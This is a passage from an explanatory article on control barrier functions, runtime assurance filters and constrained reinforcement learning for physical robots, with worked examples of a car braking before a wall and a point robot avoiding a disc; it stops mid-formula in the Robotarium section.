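# Control barrier functions and runtime assurance: blocking unsafe actions instead of penalising them

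## Constraints, safe sets and the place of a filter in the control loop

A controller computes, many times a second, which command to send to a machine's motors, brakes or control surfaces. When engineers train a neural network for this job instead of writing the rule by hand, they cannot tell from its weights what it will output in every situation. To keep the machine within a limit, such as a minimum distance or a top speed, they can penalise violations during training so that the network learns to avoid them. They can also leave the network as it is and add a separate mechanism after it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, calls this mechanism a safety filter, which checks each proposed command against the limits and modifies or replaces the unsafe ones.

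Suppose a trained network controls the accelerator and brake of a car heading straight for a wall. One way to prevent a crash is to penalise the network for every simulated crash during training. With enough practice it will probably brake in time, but nothing checks its commands after training, so if it outputs full throttle two metres from the wall, the car accelerates. The other way is to let the network output any command, but have separate software check whether the car could still stop after carrying it out, and brake if it could not. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the same split in safe reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and reward under safety limits. Researchers in that field either change the objective to penalise risk or put a filter, often called a "shield", around the learner.

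### Where the filter sits

The state of a system is the set of variables that suffices to describe it at one moment and predict what it does next. For the car, these are its position and speed. The action is whatever the controller can set at once in each control cycle. Acceleration (roughly, how far the pedals are down) is an action, but speed is not, because a car cannot jump from one speed to another. In an ordinary feedback loop, sensors measure the state, the controller uses it to choose an action, and actuators carry the action out. The changed state is then fed back to the controller for the next cycle. A learned controller is usually called a policy.

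A safety filter cuts into this loop between the controller and the actuators. It receives the current state x and the action u_des that the primary controller proposes, and it outputs the action u_act that the machine carries out:

u_act = φ(x, u_des)

Hobbs and colleagues give this function φ two aims. It must first keep the system within its limits and then, as far as that allows, keep u_act close to u_des. Most of the time the two are identical. When they are not, the two main designs work differently. A control barrier function (CBF) filter picks the action nearest u_des that satisfies a certain inequality, while a switching monitor discards u_des and hands control to a trusted backup controller. Aerospace engineers call the whole practice runtime assurance.

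φ does not depend on how the primary controller arrived at its proposal, so a team can retrain or replace the network without verifying the filter again. A more complicated network does not make that verification harder. The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell into a dive. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, a runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

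Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, state this independence as a formal result. If a filter overrides only the actions that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, a designer can optimise the controller for its task alone, and the filtered system still reaches the best performance that the safety requirement permits. They acknowledge that computing such a filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest. Real filters give up some permissiveness, robustness or generality.

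According to Hsu and colleagues, a guarantee of this kind states the conditions under which a specified class of failure will not happen. They consider it a misreading to object, as is common, that such guarantees promise absolute safety, which no machine can deliver. *Physical AI* lists conditions that include a safe starting state, a correct model of the system's motion, an available corrective action, and timing assumptions that hold. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

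### The car and the wall

Hobbs and colleagues use a model of the car small enough to solve by hand. The wall stands at position 0. The car's position x₁ is negative in front of the wall, and its speed x₂ is positive when it moves towards the wall. The action u is the acceleration, which the engine and brakes limit to the range from −1 to 1. The motion obeys

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = u,  −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

where the dot means rate of change over time. Position changes at the rate of the speed, and speed changes at the rate of the acceleration. The only limit is that the car must not go past the wall, so −x₁ ≥ 0. The states that break no limit at this moment form the constraint set, here every state with x₁ ≤ 0, whatever the speed.

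Now let the car approach at speed x₂ and brake as hard as it can, with u = −1. Its speed after t seconds is x₂ − t, so it comes to rest at t = x₂. Its average speed over that time is x₂/2, and the distance it covers is x₂²/2. The car stops in time if this distance fits into the gap that remains, that is, if x₁ + x₂²/2 ≤ 0. Multiplying by −2 gives the condition in its usual form:

h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0  (when x₂ > 0)

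A car that is standing still or moving away from the wall is safe if x₁ ≤ 0. The highest safe approach speed from position x₁ is √(−2x₁), which is 4 metres per second at 8 metres from the wall and 2 metres per second at 2 metres.

The number h has a direct physical reading. If h is positive, a car that brakes fully comes to rest h/2 metres short of the wall. If h is negative and the car has not yet reached the wall, it will hit the wall at a speed of √(−h) even under full braking. A few states show the range:

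| Position x₁ | Speed x₂ | Stopping distance | h | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 | safe |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | safe, with nothing to spare |
| −2 | 3 | 4.5 | −5 | not yet crashed, unable to stop |
| 0.5 | 1 | – | – | crashed |

The third row shows why the subject is difficult. The car is two metres from the wall and has broken no limit, but no available action will prevent a crash at about 2.2 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues call such states inevitable collision states. They belong to the constraint set but not to the safe set, which contains only the states from which the car can stay within the limit forever. Hsu and colleagues make the same point with a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

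A safe set depends on how the system is controlled. Suppose the car's emergency routine brakes at only half strength, u = −½. The stopping distance doubles to x₂², and the highest safe speed 8 metres from the wall falls from 4 metres per second to about 2.8. The safe set has shrunk, although the wall and the car are unchanged. The largest safe set that any allowed control can achieve is called the viability kernel. For this car, full braking achieves it, since no allowed action slows the car faster.

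The size of the safe set determines how much room the primary controller has to do its job. Small safe sets are easy to find. For example, all the states in which the car is parked in front of the wall form one, because a parked car can stay parked. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot confined to such a set is perfectly safe but may be too inactive to satisfy some customers. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp when they couldn't find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

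### Forward invariance and Nagumo's condition

"For all future time" is an awkward requirement, since no computer can check infinitely many moments. Control theory replaces it with a property of sets. A set S is forward invariant if the system, once inside S, never leaves it. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, write it this way, with φ(t, x) now standing for the state that the system reaches after time t from the start x:

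for every x in S and every t ≥ 0, φ(t, x) is in S

If such a set also lies inside the constraint set, every state in it is safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, treats invariance as central to safety in this sense. Forward invariance depends on both the system and its controller. When no controller has been specified, a set is called control invariant if some allowed control would make it forward invariant.

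To test for invariance, one does not need to follow the system through time. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found that it is enough to look at the edge of the set. In words: a closed set is forward invariant exactly when, at every point of its boundary, the direction in which the system is moving points into the set or runs along its edge. A system that moves continuously can only get out by crossing the boundary, and the condition rules out every crossing. If h is non-negative exactly on the set, and ẋ = f(x) describes the motion with the controller in place, the condition becomes

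ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) = 0

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, the list of its slopes in each state variable, and ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves.

For the approaching car, ḣ = −2x₂ − 2x₂u = −2x₂(1 + u). On the boundary the speed is positive, so ḣ is non-negative only if u = −1, which makes full braking the only permissible action. Then ḣ is exactly zero, and the state moves along the boundary until the car comes to rest touching the wall. Inside the boundary, Nagumo's condition does not restrict the controller.

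The formula assumes that the equations of motion have a unique solution from each starting point and that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. Without the second assumption, the test can pass an unsafe system. Suppose a car rolls towards a wall at a constant speed of 1, and the region in front of the wall is described by h = −x₁³, which is non-negative exactly when x₁ ≤ 0. Then ḣ = −3x₁², which is zero at the wall, so the car passes the test but still hits the wall. Ghorbal and Sogokon warn of a similar problem at corners, where several limits meet and the boundary is not smooth.

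Nagumo's condition also explains why a check on the present state alone acts too late. Suppose a monitor checks only the limit, −x₁ ≥ 0. The rate of change of −x₁ is −x₂, which does not contain the action u. If the car reaches the wall with any forward speed, this rate is negative whatever the brakes do. A fixed buffer does not solve this. A rule that brakes fully at 2 metres from the wall works up to a speed of 2 metres per second and fails at 3, while a car moving at half a metre per second needs only about 12 centimetres to stop.

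Monitoring h is much better than monitoring the distance, but the monitor must also consider the proposed action. If the car is at x₁ = −2 with speed 1.9, then h = 0.39 and the state is safe. Suppose the network now proposes full throttle and the car carries it out for a tenth of a second. The car reaches −1.805 with speed 2.0, and h drops to −0.39. Even if the monitor then applies full braking, the car still crashes at about 0.6 metres per second. Had the car braked during that tenth of a second, h would have stayed at 0.39. The filter therefore takes both the state and the proposed action as inputs, so that it can check where the action would lead while a safe alternative still exists.

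### Origins

Nagumo (1942) published the theorem in the proceedings of Japan's Physico-Mathematical Society. Other mathematicians later rediscovered it independently, including Bony and Brezis around 1970, according to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019).

Work on engineering backup controllers began with factory software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to let plants install new control programs without shutting down. The standard safeguard ran copies of one program on several computers and followed the majority. An upgrade therefore had no effect until it reached most of the computers, and then a single bug in it could bring the system down. Their Simplex architecture let different programs run side by side, with a trusted safety controller ready to take over from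 the new one. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members put bugs of their choice into the control software, and the bugs did not worsen the balancing. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

Control barrier functions developed from work in formal verification. Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) showed how to prove that a system never enters an unsafe region, without computing all the states it can reach. Their barrier certificate is a function that is positive on the unsafe region, zero or negative on the starting states, and not increasing wherever it equals zero. With the sign reversed, the last requirement is Nagumo's. Such a certificate verifies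 a finished system but does not specify which action to take.

The first control barrier functions added the choice of action, but in effect they required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set instead of only at its edge. With the h used above for the car, only u = −1 satisfies ḣ ≥ 0 at any forward speed, so a car a kilometre from the wall would have to brake as hard as one about to hit it. In 2014, *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, loosened the requirement by using a function that grows without bound near the edge of the set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, by Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2017), introduced the form now in general use. This is the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h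 may fall quickly far from the edge but not at all on it. Viability theory, from which the viability kernel takes its name, already included the special case ḣ ≥ −h. The 2016 paper also proved that, under mild assumptions, any set that a controller can keep forward invariant satisfies the barrier condition for some α, so the condition excludes no set that Nagumo's allows.

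## What penalties during training can and cannot secure

A safety filter leaves the policy as it is. Penalties work earlier, by shaping which actions the policy comes to propose, so what they can secure depends on how training works. In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the policy picks an action, and the simulator returns the next state and a number, the reward, that measures progress on the task. One run from start to finish is an episode. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. It aims to maximise the expected return

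J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the policy, E is the average over chance, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This sum contains no limits unless an engineer puts them there.

### A fixed price for each violation

The simplest way to add a limit is to subtract a penalty p from the reward whenever the policy violates it. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that is worth 1 more than the safe route but ends in a crash with probability 0.001. The average gain from the shortcut is

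1 − 0.001p

which is positive for every penalty below 1,000. A penalty of 500 looks severe next to a gain of 1, yet the shortcut still earns 0.5 per run on average, and a perfectly trained policy takes it every time. Over 10,000 runs, it crashes about 10 times. Nothing has gone wrong in the training, because the policy does exactly what the reward asks for.

With a penalty of 2,000, the shortcut loses 1 per run on average, so the best policy avoids it. But the algorithm has to learn this from samples. In 1,000 tries of the shortcut, the chance of seeing no crash is 37%, and without a crash the size of the penalty has no effect on learning. If crashes occur, the results vary so much that estimating the average to within about 0.5 takes about 16,000 tries. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in robot training in *CBF-RL*: collisions are rare, so the policy seldom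 experiences the consequences of an unsafe action, and learning becomes slow and unstable.

A penalty can also be so high that the system never learns the task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot ran the circle but spent a great deal of time outside the zone. With a coefficient of 5, it mostly stayed inside the zone but never learned to earn any reward.

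Some designers end the episode at the first violation instead. This acts as an implicit penalty, because the policy loses the reward it would still have collected. If it earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, it loses at most 100 by crashing, which is far too little to make the shortcut unattractive. If the reward is negative, ending the episode encourages violations. A robot that loses 1 point per second until it reaches its goal can improve its score by crashing early, unless the designer adds a penalty larger than the points saved.

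### When a large enough penalty is sufficient

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that, under certain assumptions, there is a finite threshold p* such that any penalty above it makes every optimal policy safe. Each of these policies also achieves as high a return as any safe policy can.

The proof compares states inside the viability kernel, the largest safe set, with states outside it, from which failure is certain within some number of steps T. Inside the kernel, a policy can stay safe and never pay the penalty, so the return it can achieve has a lower bound that does not depend on p. Outside, the penalty is at most T steps away. If R is the highest reward per step available there, the best achievable return V from such a state satisfies

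V ≤ R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − pγᵀ

The right-hand side falls without limit as p grows, so once p is large enough, leaving the kernel is worse than staying in it, whatever the reward outside.

The threshold can be very large because of the factor γᵀ. If the car from the previous section is 8 metres from the wall and moving slightly faster than its highest safe speed of 4 metres per second, it hits the wall after almost 4 seconds of full braking, or about 40 steps at ten control cycles per second. Discounted back to the moment of the mistake, the penalty is about 1/68 of its full size with γ = 0.9 and about two thirds with γ = 0.99. The required penalty grows exponentially with the time between losing control and failing, so Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure.

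The size of the penalty needed also depends on the reward. In one example, a simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When it was rewarded only for reaching its target orbit at rest, any positive penalty was enough. When it received a reward of 1 for being near the target distance at any speed, it could collect reward on a path that led to failure, and the penalty had to be 111.

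The theorem assumes a deterministic system, bounded rewards, an upper bound on the time to failure, and an algorithm that finds the exact optimum. The shortcut does not fit these assumptions because its crash is random. Its penalty threshold is 1 divided by the crash probability, so a designer who does not know how small that probability is cannot know which penalty suffices. If every available action carries some risk, no state is safe in the theorem's sense, and Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in that case. They also leave open whether any finite penalty suffices when a neural network only approximates the optimum, as it usually does in practice.

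Many current algorithms also reward the policy for keeping its choices partly random, which helps it explore. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty makes such a policy fully safe, because the policy gives every action, including the unsafe ones, some probability. A larger penalty can make the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer likes. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, and engineers often deploy only that action. In theory, the penalty should therefore be as high as possible, but a very high penalty can make training neural networks numerically unstable.

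### Capping the expected cost

Instead of choosing a price, a designer can set a budget. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and adds a separate cost c, for instance 1 for each step in a forbidden zone. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that meet

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is the budget. This spares the designer the search for the right penalty, but it limits only an average. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, leaving discounting aside. A policy that spends 25 steps of every episode in the forbidden zone meets the budget. So does a policy that stays out of the zone in 39 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth inside it. If a crash costs 1, a budget of 0.001 allows the robot to take its shortcut on every run. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning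 under Safety Filtering*, object to the framework on this ground: it can permit rare but catastrophic failures on individual runs.

In theory, a budget of zero closes this gap. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that positive budgets suit soft limits, such as battery use or wear, but not catastrophic failures, because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable.

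A fixed penalty cannot in general single out the best policy when the crash budget is above zero. If the robot may crash at most 0.0005 times per run on average, the best policy takes the shortcut half the time. But the optimal policy always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 1,000, and never takes it if the penalty is above 1,000. At exactly 1,000, all policies score the same, including those that exceed the budget. Massiani and colleagues make this point with a similar two-action example.

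The Lagrangian method therefore adjusts the penalty during training. It uses a multiplier ν, which acts as the current price of one unit of cost, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost.
2. Raise the multiplier if the cost is above the budget and lower it if the cost is below, but never let it go below zero: ν ← max(0, ν + a(J_C − d)), where a sets the step size.
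3. Update the policy to increase reward minus ν times cost.

With a budget of 25, a step size of 0.01 and a multiplier that starts at zero, training might go like this:

| Batch | Average cost | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 65 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 45 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.0 |

The policy exceeds its budget in the first three batches because the multiplier takes time to build up. In the third batch the cost is falling fast, but the multiplier still rises, and by the fifth batch the policy is more cautious than the budget requires. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this delay can keep training cycling between violations and excessive caution. A common remedy uses a PID controller from control engineering, which responds to the size and trend of the error as well as its accumulated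 sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning and should not be confused with a hard safety filter.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, replaces the slowly moving multiplier with a fresh calculation at every update. It estimates how reward and cost would respond to a small change Δ in the network's weights, and solves

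maximise gᵀΔ subject to J_C(π) + bᵀΔ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the slopes of reward and cost with respect to the weights, and H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's behaviour. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the estimates are still accurate. If no permitted change brings the cost within the budget, CPO uses that update only to reduce the cost.

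Achiam and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the idealised update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old. The guarantee is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400ε, so even an ε of 0.1 allows an overshoot of 140. In their experiments CPO did far better than that, and in the two simplest tasks it held the cost almost exactly at the budget. The Lagrangian method they compared it with usually met the budget by the end but not throughout. In one task its cost jumped when the robot learned to run. Later tests have been less favourable to CPO. On four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots with hazards and speed limits, *SteinGate* (2026) found its cost close to or above the budget for long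 stretches of training.

### Why trained policies still break limits

A policy trained in one of these ways may break a limit for four reasons. The objective may permit the violation, as with the shortcut and the positive budget. The policy may still be learning. Training may stop before the violations are gone. The policy may also meet a state that it never saw in training.

Violations during training are hard to avoid, because the algorithm learns what is unsafe by trying it. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured these violations in a benchmark of eight simulated tasks. On two tasks, pushing a block among hazards and circling inside a boundary, all four constrained methods tracked went noticeably over budget during training. On a task with a speed limit for a humanoid robot, one method's average cost over all of training was more than twice the budget, although its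 final policy stayed within it. Such violations do no damage in a simulator, but they matter when a robot learns on real hardware or continues to learn after deployment.

How safe a policy is at the end of training depends heavily on the method. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps on three difficulty levels and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. PPO, a standard RL algorithm that here ignored the costs, was safe in 12% of cases. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward raised this to 50% overall, with 88% on the easiest level and 25% on the hardest. The Lagrangian version of PPO reached 96%, though with low rewards.

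A safe policy in this sense can still break limits in every episode, as long as the average stays low. Wagner and colleagues applied a stricter test. They set the budget to zero and counted the episodes without any violation. In one of the harder tasks, a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards:

| Method | Reward | Cost per episode | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS (a simplified relative of CPO) | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
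| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO (their own method) | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

The safer methods in this table achieved less. CPO had the most episodes without a violation, but it failed at the task and still broke a limit in about one episode in seven. The objective no longer permits violations here, so the remaining ones have another cause. Wagner and colleagues attribute them partly to sparse cost signals and noise in the estimated slopes, which affect all these methods. A zero budget also creates a problem for the Lagrangian method. The cost can never fall below the budget, so the multiplier can only rise, and the result depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value.

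These methods do better when the limit is easier to satisfy. On a speed limit for a one-legged hopping robot, CPO and SB-TRPO had practically no violations and earned good rewards. The methods are also improving. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violations in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two navigation tasks, with returns close to the best of the older methods. That rate could still mean up to 50 episodes with violations in every 10,000, and whether that is acceptable depends on the application.

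More training on the same states does not help with states that training never produced. If a car has practised only on dry roads, the penalties have shaped its braking for dry roads, and nothing ensures that it brakes early enough on ice. There is less evidence on this point. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum to lean to one side without falling past 90 degrees, then disturbed its actions at random, which they had not done in training. Policies that had received more reward for randomness stayed further from the limit and withstood stronger disturbances, but leaned less far towards their target. When the team repeated the experiment with the hopping robot, some of the most robust policies stood still.

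### What penalties do well

Penalties are common because the algorithm needs only a signal that a violation has occurred, not equations for how the machine moves or a description of the states from which it can stay safe. In one CRAX task, a six-legged robot must walk with certain feet off the ground. The simulator can easily penalise each forbidden contact, but it would be hard to write a function that identifies every state from which the robot can keep walking this way.

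A trained policy also needs no extra computation at run time. Many filters solve an optimisation problem at every control step, which Yang and colleagues consider a poor fit for humanoid robots with little onboard computing power. Because the policy learns about hazards in advance, it can also plan around them. In an example episode from CRAX, a policy trained with plain PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while one trained with a constraint went around most of the hazards and still reached 31.

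Penalties during training may be enough for soft limits. When Tomilin and colleagues changed the budget from 25 to either 15 or 35, the Lagrangian method adapted to the new value in every task. Tightening the budget reduced reward much more than loosening it increased reward. For limits that must never be broken, Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their training method with safeguards at deployment.

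## How a control barrier function filters an action

A control barrier function (CBF) filter acts while a policy is in use, replacing each unacceptable action with the nearest acceptable one, whereas penalties shape the policy beforehand. An action is acceptable if it meets the barrier condition, which extends Nagumo's condition from the edge of the safe set to its interior.

### Why the boundary is not enough

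Nagumo's condition requires ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0 and does not restrict the controller elsewhere. If a filter enforced only this condition on the car heading for the wall, the car could drive at full throttle until h reached zero, when the filter would apply full braking. Hobbs and colleagues consider this impractical because the boundary has no volume. A computer that checks the state ten times a second will almost never find the car exactly on it. The value of h can be positive at one check and negative at the next, as in the earlier example of a tenth of a second at full throttle.

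The barrier condition applies everywhere in the safe set instead, and becomes stricter as h shrinks:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, so at the edge this is Nagumo's condition again.

For the simplest choice, α(h) = h, a short calculation shows that h can never become negative. Multiply h by eᵗ. The product changes at the rate (ḣ + h)eᵗ, which the barrier condition keeps at or above zero, so the product never drops below its starting value h(0). Therefore

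h(t) ≥ h(0)e⁻ᵗ

If h starts at 3, it is still at least 1.1 after one second and at least 0.15 after three. It can get arbitrarily close to zero but cannot cross it.

### What the theorems guarantee

To test an action, the filter needs to work out how that action affects h. CBF theory usually assumes that the system moves according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where f describes how the state changes when the action is zero, and g describes what the action adds. Many robots and vehicles fit this form, because their motion responds in proportion to forces and torques. For the car, f = (x₂, 0), since a coasting car changes its position but not its speed, and g = (0, 1), since the action changes only the speed. The rate of change of h then splits into two parts:

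ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

These parts contain the Lie derivatives of h. L_f h is the rate at which h would change with the action at zero, which we compute by multiplying each slope of h by the matching component of f and adding the results. L_g h is the amount that one unit of action adds to this rate. For h = −2x₁ − x₂², the slopes are −2 and −2x₂, so both Lie derivatives equal −2x₂. L_f h is negative because a coasting car gets closer to the wall, and L_g h is negative because acceleration lengthens the stopping distance. If the limit itself moves, as with another vehicle on the road, h also depends on time, and *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) adds the partial derivative of h with respect to time to the total rate of change.

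Ames and colleagues define a CBF as follows. Let D be a region of states that contains the safe set, and let h be a continuously differentiable function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Then h is a control barrier function on D if some α satisfies

sup [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)) for every x in D

The supremum, sup, is the highest value that the allowed actions can reach. In practice, the definition requires every state in D to have at least one allowed action that meets the barrier condition.

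The main theorem is that any controller that meets the barrier condition throughout D keeps the safe set forward invariant, provided that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary and the controller is Lipschitz continuous. The gradient condition is needed for the same reason as in Nagumo's test. Lipschitz continuity means that a small change in the state changes the action by at most a proportional amount. The theorem holds however the controller chooses among the acceptable actions, so the proposals can come from any source, provided that the filtered result satisfies these assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that the controller updates its action continuously, which no digital controller does.

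The theorem also covers states outside the safe set, where h is negative. There −α(h) is positive, so the barrier condition forces h to rise. With α(h) = h, a state at h = −1 climbs to at least −0.37 within a second. Ames and colleagues stress that this is useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of the safe set. They also describe a test on a two-wheeled, Segway-type robot that falls over without active balancing. The filter had to keep the robot's lean within 15 degrees. When someone kicked the robot, it stayed upright with the filter and fell without it.

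This recovery works only where D extends beyond the safe set, that is, where the actuators are strong enough to make h rise. The car's brakes are too weak for this. At 2 metres from the wall and a speed of 3, h is −5, and the condition with α(h) = h requires u ≤ −1.83, nearly twice what the brakes can deliver. No choice of α changes this, because the car will hit the wall even at full braking.

The converse theorem explains why the barrier condition excludes no set that Nagumo's allows. If the safe set is compact (closed and bounded), the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary, and some controller keeps the set forward invariant, then h is a CBF on that set. For each value r, there is a fastest rate at which h falls among safe states with h ≤ r. Compactness makes this rate finite, and Nagumo's condition makes it shrink to zero as r does, so any α that stays above this rate satisfies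 the barrier condition. The car's safe set is unbounded because the car may be any distance from the wall, so the theorem does not cover it, but full braking always gives ḣ = 0 and therefore satisfies the condition for every α.

### The smallest correction

In a given state, L_f h, L_g h and α(h) are plain numbers, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. It divides the possible actions into an acceptable half and an unacceptable half. The filter then solves

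minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. Computers solve such problems quickly and reliably. On the Segway, a small onboard computer solved it in 0.4 milliseconds on average.

With a single barrier and no limits on the actuators, there is a formula for the answer. First compute the margin by which the proposed action meets the condition:

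η = L_f h + L_g h u_des + α(h)

If η is zero or positive, the proposal passes unchanged. If η is negative, the filter outputs

u_act = u_des − η (L_g h)ᵀ / ‖L_g h‖²

Geometrically, this is a projection. The filter moves the proposal straight to the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable actions and stops there.

The projection is easier to see with a robot moving in a plane than with the car. Treat the robot as a point p whose velocity is the action, so ṗ = u. Its desired velocity is u_des = −p, which points straight at a goal at (0, 0) and shrinks as the robot gets nearer. The robot must stay outside a disc of radius 1 centred at c = (2, 0), so h = ‖p − c‖² − 1. At p = (3, 2), h is 4, its gradient is (2, 4), and the desired velocity is (−3, −2). With α(h) = h, the margin is −14 + 4 = −10, so the formula changes the velocity to (−2, 0). This reduces the component of the velocity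 toward the disc's centre and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

Which safe action is closest depends on how the designer weights changes in different actuators. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of the filter with adjustable weights. If a change to the second velocity component is weighted four times as heavily as a change to the first, the same proposal becomes (−0.5, −0.75) instead. Both outputs meet the barrier condition exactly but send the robot in quite different directions.

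Actuator limits enter the program as additional linear constraints. Clipping the formula's output to the limits afterwards is risky because the clipped action may no longer meet the barrier condition. Whether any action satisfies all the constraints depends on the choice of h.

### The car in numbers

For the approaching car with α(h) = h, the barrier condition is −2x₂(1 + u) + h ≥ 0. Solving for the action gives

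u ≤ h/(2x₂) − 1

The filter applies the lower of this bound and the proposed acceleration. Suppose that a badly trained network always proposes full throttle, u = 1:

| Position x₁ | Speed x₂ | h | Upper bound on u | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1 | 15 | 6.5 | 1 (unchanged) |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.56 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| −0.72 | 1.2 | 0 | −1 | −1 (full braking) |

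In the second row the car may still accelerate, but only at half strength. In the third it must brake at about three quarters of full force. The bound never goes below −1 as long as h is non-negative, so the filter never requires more braking than the car can produce. If the car is standing still or rolling away from the wall, the filter allows every action.

The choice of α determines how early the filter steps in. Take α(h) = ah and a car that starts 10 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, with a network that proposes to hold this speed. The filter first touches the brakes when ah = 2x₂, which happens 2 + 2/a metres from the wall. After that, h falls exactly as fast as the condition permits, and one can calculate the rest of the approach:

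| a | Braking begins at | Hardest braking | Time to reach 0.5 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 m | 31% of full force | 11 s |
| 1 | 4 m | 74% | 5.3 s |
| 4 | 2.5 m | over 99% | 5.0 s |

The last possible point to brake is 2 metres from the wall. With a = 4, the filter waits almost until that point, then reaches 90% of full force within about 0.6 seconds. With a = 0.25, the passengers barely notice the braking, but the trip takes twice as long. As a grows, the filter approaches the rule that acts only on the boundary, and as a approaches zero, it approaches the older requirement that h never fall.

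A small a also causes unnecessary corrections. If one unit is a metre, the straight line from the point robot's position at (3, 2) to its goal clears the disc by 11 centimetres, so the robot would not have hit anything without the filter. The filter with a = 1 still changed its course because h was falling too fast. With a = 5, the robot completes the trip without a correction, but a robot heading for the disc gets its correction later and more abruptly.

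### The Robotarium

The Robotarium, a laboratory that anyone can use over the internet, relies on the guarantee not depending on the controller. Users upload MATLAB or Python programs that control a group of small wheeled robots in an arena of about 3.7 by 4.3 metres. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the laboratory's operators could not realistically verify every program in advance and did not want to make users responsible for collisions, so they treat each program as a black box and pass its commands through a CBF filter.

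Every pair of robots has its own barrier function

h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖² − Δ²

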